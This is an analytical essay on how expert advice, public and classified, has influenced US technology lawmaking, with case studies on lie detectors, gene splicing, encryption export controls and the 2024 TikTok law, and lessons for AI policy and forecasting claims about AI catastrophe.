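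Executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even harder to check. Suppose one executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The outcome would be only 1.1 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first, which is almost no evidence about who was right. A catastrophe would favour the first estimate by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

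Forecasters can earn trust by answering many smaller questions first. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Daniel Kokotajlo has forecast about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so this one can't show by itself whether he forecasts well. A senator could learn more by asking him and a sceptic for 20 forecasts each about the next 12 months, then comparing their average scores a year later.

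### Mistakes in public hearings

Public testimony is easier to check than private briefings, but speakers still get things wrong. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators often repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies advance American values by building it.

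Leach observes that senators tended to drop witnesses' caveats. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but added that current systems could not. Two months later Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. Leach does not trace the claim back to Altman, so Blumenthal may have picked it up elsewhere. Senator Durbin, whom she also quotes, kept some of the uncertainty by talking about AI's "potential".

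Leach sorted statements into themes and judged them against critical writing about the technology industry. She did not set out to measure their accuracy and did not compare them with later events. Part of Altman's forecast has since come true. AI models have made new discoveries in mathematics, but they have not produced the cures he hoped for.

She also says witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her own list does not support a word that strong. Of the 21 witnesses on it, she labels only eight simply as industry. Three more have mixed labels, including Bengio, who has spent years warning about what the companies are building. Elsewhere in the paper, she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants.

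Readers can find these problems because the hearings have public transcripts, but nobody can check the briefing on Iraqi drones that way. The officials may have left out the Air Force's doubts, or they may have mentioned them briefly and Nelson forgot.

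## Whether expert advice improved past technology law

Accurate advice can still lead to a bad law, and a law can turn out well for reasons unrelated to the advice. Four cases from American history show how experts' claims contributed to decisions on lie detectors, gene splicing, encryption and the video app TikTok.

To judge whether advice improved a law, it helps to know what experts told legislators and who else could hear it, and then to compare the advice with the law's text. A provision that repeats an expert's distinction is better evidence of influence than a vote that came soon after a briefing. It is harder to work out what legislators would have done without the advice. The experts deserve little credit if unions, companies or party leaders were about to win the same law anyway. Later evidence can show whether the law dealt with a real problem at a reasonable cost. Failed bills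 belong in the comparison too, because sometimes the better outcome is no law.

### Lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and the examiner treats unusual reactions as signs of lying. In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) how well polygraphs work. The Reagan administration was moving that year to test many more federal employees and to penalise those who refused. The tests would be used to investigate leaks and to screen staff with access to secrets.

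*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, published by the Office of Technology Assessment in November 1983, gave no overall accuracy figure because examiners used several kinds of test and researchers had obtained widely differing results. It found some evidence that polygraphs help to investigate a specific crime, but very little evidence that they work for screening. It considered only whether the tests were valid, and left privacy, ethics and usefulness to Congress.

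Screening is harder because few of the people tested have done anything wrong. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and the test catches 80% of spies but also fails 10% of honest people. It will catch eight spies and wrongly flag 999 honest employees. In a criminal investigation with five suspects, one of them guilty, the same test would produce far fewer false accusations for each culprit it caught.

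Anyone could dispute OTA's review. The American Polygraph Association, whose members could lose their livelihoods, reprinted it in its journal alongside *Safeguarding National Security Information and Polygraph Examinations of Federal Employees* (Willard, 1983), a Justice Department official's testimony on the administration's policy. Members of Congress examined the accuracy of the tests again at a public hearing, and the House Committee on Education and Labor (1987) published the full record.

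Five years after the review, Congress restricted lie detector tests, mainly for private-sector workers, although the committee had asked OTA about federal employees. The U.S. Congress' *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988) bars most private employers from using the tests to screen staff or applicants, but exempts federal, state and local governments. According to Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989), the Act ended about 85% of the tests then given. The CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an internal memo, recorded votes of 69 to 27 in the Senate and 254 to 158 in the House, and noted that the bill already contained exemptions for the agency.

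OTA's influence is clearest in one of the Act's exceptions, which follows OTA's distinction between investigation and screening. A private employer may still ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if there is reason to suspect that person. Congress also let security firms and drug companies keep testing some job applicants, although OTA's findings did not support this.

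Congress would probably have passed some law on workplace polygraphs without OTA's review, which seems to have affected the law's content more than its passage. Unions had campaigned against workplace polygraphs for years and had already won legislation in more than 20 states. The same scientific findings did not stop polygraph screening in government, where no comparable campaign succeeded and a series of spy cases had made officials keener on testing.

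Twenty years later, the National Research Council reviewed the science again. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees, and that people might be able to beat the test, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The two reviews are not fully independent, since both relied partly on the same weak research, but no evidence from the intervening two decades had overturned OTA's view.

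The Department of Energy did not follow the Academies' advice immediately either. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham acknowledged the findings in April 2003 but kept polygraph screening for his department's staff. Congress had told the department to take the review into account, and in October 2006 the department stopped giving screening tests without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

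This is a fairly clear case of published advice helping to produce a better law for private employees, who no longer risk losing a job because of a test that two expert reviews found unfit for the purpose.

### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments because they feared that altered strains of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might escape and spread disease. They had no evidence of harm and later described their warning as conjecture. The following year about 150 scientists met in California and agreed on conditions for resuming work, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules for the research it funded.

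Those rules did not bind private companies, and in 1977 members of both chambers introduced bills to close the gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's was the strictest. The journalist Walter Sullivan reported that new findings had by then convinced some of the scientists who first warned of the risks that the work could be done "in absolute safety", and that they were lobbying hard against the toughest provisions. Researchers also worried that a federal law would leave states and cities free to add stricter limits.

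Much of the new evidence reached Washington before other scientists could examine it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the more cautious, sent copies of a long letter to NIH's director arguing for looser rules. A scientific conference that June led to a letter to Congress with 137 signatures opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that sided with the researchers. Infectious disease specialists also met that month in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman soon wrote to NIH that they agreed the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not cause an epidemic, but the meeting's papers were not published until 1978.

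In September Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing, sent NIH an unpublished manuscript. He and a colleague had shown that living bacteria could cut and rejoin DNA from different species. He reasoned that if such combinations already occurred in nature, the ones scientists made were less novel than people feared. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill later that month, citing the new evidence. A House bill got through committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote, and Congress passed no law.

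Critics said that the lobbyists had oversold these findings. Some participants in the Falmouth meeting had not agreed to dismiss the danger that the laboratory strain might pass its new genes to hardier wild bacteria, and they objected that the chairman's letter left it out. Cohen's bacteria had rejoined DNA under conditions he had arranged, so his experiment did not show that the process was common or that every laboratory combination had a natural equivalent. A more direct test came only after the bills had died. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and in 1979 they reported that mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

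The lobbyists seem to have been right about the danger, although the critics had a good case about the evidence. In nearly 50 years nobody has traced an epidemic to gene splicing of this kind. NIH relaxed its rules in stages, and altered bacteria now make insulin for people with diabetes. Kennedy's bill would probably have slowed that work for little gain in safety. But legislators in 1977 could not have known this from the manuscripts and letters they received. Those came from people who wanted to do the research, a few of whom also had ties to the first biotechnology companies.

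It is also uncertain how much the scientists' campaign mattered. Members of Congress disagreed about whether states could set stricter rules, and universities lobbied through their own channels. NIH's rules stayed in force, which made a law seem less urgent.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled the same question more openly. Its mayor wanted to stop the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the two universities paused their riskier experiments while a board of eight local citizens with no stake in the research studied the matter. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The board had come close to the position of NIH's scientists without relying on unpublished findings.

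### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated exports of strong encryption as weapons exports. In practice, firms could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the limits also weakened what they sold to Americans.

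Officials defended the controls on encryption partly in secret briefings, where they could tell legislators which foreign communications the government was able to read and what it would lose if strong encryption spread. Software companies and university cryptographers were not present to respond.

Congress asked the National Academies to study cryptography policy. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances and heard the classified case. They included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The cleared members reported in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the secrets mattered for particular operations but were not essential to understanding the policy or deciding how it should change, so people without clearances could join the debate.

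This finding was valuable because critics without a clearance could only suspect that the secrets were unimportant. Readers had to trust the 13 members' word, but the members had nothing obvious to gain from playing down the secrets, and some had spent their careers keeping them.

The committee recommended that the government promote the widespread use of encryption and gradually relax the export controls without abolishing them. It also complained that officials had not fully explained why they rejected some alternatives.

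The executive branch then loosened the controls by regulation, and Congress passed none of the bills on the subject. At the end of 1996, responsibility for most commercial encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. From January 2000, companies could export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review. In between, the Clinton administration spent several years promoting systems that would have let the government obtain people's keys, though the committee had warned against pushing such systems before anyone had shown that they worked.

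The controls might well have fallen without the committee. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American ones were losing sales, and publishers of encryption software were challenging the rules in court. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, which made the official limits harder to defend. The committee probably contributed by weakening the argument that only people with access to classified information could judge the controls.

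Strong encryption now protects bank payments, online shopping and private messages, so loosening the controls looks right. But the policy also means that police and intelligence agencies cannot read some criminals' messages, as the committee expected. Outsiders can see the benefits far more easily than they can measure what the agencies lost.

### TikTok

The TikTok law is the clearest recent case of Congress legislating after classified briefings. About 170 million Americans used the app, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. US officials feared that China's government could demand the users' data or secretly alter which videos they saw.

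In late February or early March 2024, intelligence and law enforcement officials secretly briefed members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The briefing led the committee to hurry, according to Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024). On 5 March, two members introduced a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. On 7 March, the committee held a second closed session with officials from the Justice Department, the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence, Axios (2024) reported. The committee's plan for the day, *Legislation to Protect Americans from the National Security Threat* (2024), restricted staff attendance to aides with a high-level clearance. Members then approved the bill 50 to 0, about 48 hours after its introduction.

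Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's Republican chair, said members had "witnessed firsthand, in real time" how China could use TikTok to manipulate Americans. News From The States understood her to mean the closed session, but she may have meant the flood of calls against the bill that TikTok users made to congressional offices that week.

The committee heard about the risks from China and, according to Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, about the constitutional problems of singling out one company. There is no sign that anyone in the room disputed the officials' account of the threat. TikTok's chief executive had testified to the committee in public a year earlier, but he could not have replied to secret claims that officials made later.

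A wider briefing for House members on 12 March had less effect. It "seemed to change few minds", according to Freking (2024), in *House overwhelmingly votes to ban TikTok if its Chinese owner doesn’t sell*, and left each side surer of its view. Robert Garcia and Sara Jacobs, both California Democrats, were unpersuaded. Garcia said his opinion had not changed, and Jacobs said that nothing she had heard was "unique to TikTok" and that every social media platform did the same things. Her remark is unusually informative for a classified briefing, because outsiders can learn from it what kind of evidence was missing. The House passed the bill on 13 March by 352 votes to 65. In April the Senate passed a revised version by 79 to 18, as part of a package that also contained military aid for Ukraine and Israel, so some senators who voted yes may not have wanted the TikTok provisions.

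Congress might have acted without the briefings, though probably more slowly. President Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but courts blocked him. ByteDance negotiated security measures with the government in 2021 and 2022 without reaching an agreement. By 2024 both parties wanted to be tough on China, and the Biden White House had helped write the bill. The secret briefings best explain why a committee approved it in only two days.

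There is at least a written record of the officials' secret case. In July 2024 the committee voted to give the Justice Department the classified transcript of the March session, to help it defend the law in court. House rules required the vote, according to Rodgers (2024) in *Chair Rodgers Opening Statement at Full Committee Business Meeting*. PYMNTS's *House Committee Votes to Aid Defense of TikTok Ban* reported that the committee had no plans to publish the transcript, but historians may one day be able to check what members heard.

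In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law and said it had relied on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see that evidence and so could not have rebutted it.

The ruling does not show that the briefers were right. The justices asked whether Congress could reasonably infer a danger from what was publicly known, and they gave legislators' predictions "substantial deference". They accepted that China might not yet have used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data. They upheld the law because of data collection alone and did not endorse the claim about manipulated videos. As with encryption, the public facts were enough for the decision, so it is unclear why legislators needed to hear the case in secret.

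The app never disappeared for long. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed the deadline, and his attorney general wrote to companies such as Apple and Google, assuring them that the government would not enforce the law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that this amounted to letting a president set aside an act of Congress. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture with mostly American owners. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to PolitiFact. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, pointed out that the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years before.

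Congress had required that any sale end TikTok's "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses videos. But ByteDance still licenses its algorithm to the new joint venture. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law as rushed but considered the risk real, argued in a letter to the joint venture that Congress had meant to prevent exactly this arrangement. The joint venture says it will inspect the code for Chinese interference. Markey replied that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and that a Justice Department official had earlier estimated that reviewing them would take three years.

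In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the new version of TikTok "poses no such risk" to government devices, relying on statements in a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer. The opinion also said that the venture had revised the algorithm and its security, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026). On 10 August the White House budget director lifted the ban on TikTok on official phones and computers in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026). Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) took the reversal as a sign that the original alarm had been a "moral panic". Some legislators remain worried. TikTok is due to answer questions about Chinese influence at a public House roundtable on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), a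 Russian newspaper's summary of an American report.

It is therefore hard to call the law a success. If the briefers were right about the algorithm, ByteDance still supplies it, and if they were wrong, Congress forced a sale to prevent something that was not going to happen. The best argument for the law is that an American-controlled company is now responsible for users' data, and ByteDance would have had little reason to give up control without a legal threat. Whether the data is any safer depends on details that the joint venture has mostly not published.

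### What the four cases have in common

| Case | How private the advice was | Published evidence | Opposing experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detectors, 1983–88 | Public report and hearings | Yes, before the law | Yes, in public | Ban on most private testing, which a later review supported |
| Gene splicing, 1977–78 | Public hearings, plus private letters and manuscripts | Partly, and some of it too late | Yes, but they often had not seen the data | No federal law; the feared epidemics have not occurred |
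| Encryption, 1993–2000 | Secret briefings, then a public report | Yes, from 1996 | Absent from the secret briefings, but able to answer the report | Looser export rules, now widely accepted |
| TikTok, 2024–26 | Classified sessions just before the votes | Some on the risk, none showing that China had used the app | None known in the closed sessions | Forced sale, with its central aim in dispute |

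The four cases do not show that published advice makes better law than secret advice. Unpublished evidence on gene splicing helped bring about a result that has held up well. TikTok is not a clear failure either. It is the most recent of the four cases and may be too new to judge, since 20 years passed before the Academies reviewed polygraphs a second time.

Four cases are also too few to separate a pattern from luck. Suppose two outcomes were good and two were bad, and a coin toss decided whether each case had some feature. The feature would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. Anyone who checked five unrelated features of this kind would have a nearly even chance of finding at least one perfect match. These cases differ in far more than five ways, including the decade, the cost of the law and the strength of the lobbies.

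These cases are also not a random sample, because large disputes leave records and quiet briefings seldom do. In two of the cases, gene splicing and encryption, experts argued for lighter rules, and later events largely supported their advice. Caution would look wiser if the set included asbestos, leaded petrol or tobacco, where legislators acted late on sound warnings.

AI differs from all four subjects in ways that weaken the comparison. Lie detectors changed so little that a review from 1983 was still a sound guide when Congress voted in 1988. A review of frontier models could be out of date within months, as happened with part of the Academies' 2025 study of AI and biology. Legislators may therefore have to rely on quicker and less thoroughly checked advice, like the manuscripts of 1977.

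Fewer people also have access to the evidence on AI risk. Dozens of university laboratories could repeat a gene-splicing experiment, and cryptographers anywhere could try to break a published cipher, but outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased AI model. TikTok is the closest parallel, because a private company controlled the code and the government kept its case secret. Outsiders have had more trouble learning who was right about TikTok than about the other technologies.

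Gene splicing is the closest precedent for the warnings of an AI catastrophe, and people who doubt those warnings can fairly cite it. But decades of experiments without an epidemic are good evidence about the risks of gene splicing because scientists have kept doing much the same thing. Years of safe use of today's AI models would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would be a different kind of system. Congress could also drop Kennedy's bill knowing that NIH's safety rules still covered most of the research, whereas in 2026 the federal framework for testing frontier models was voluntary.
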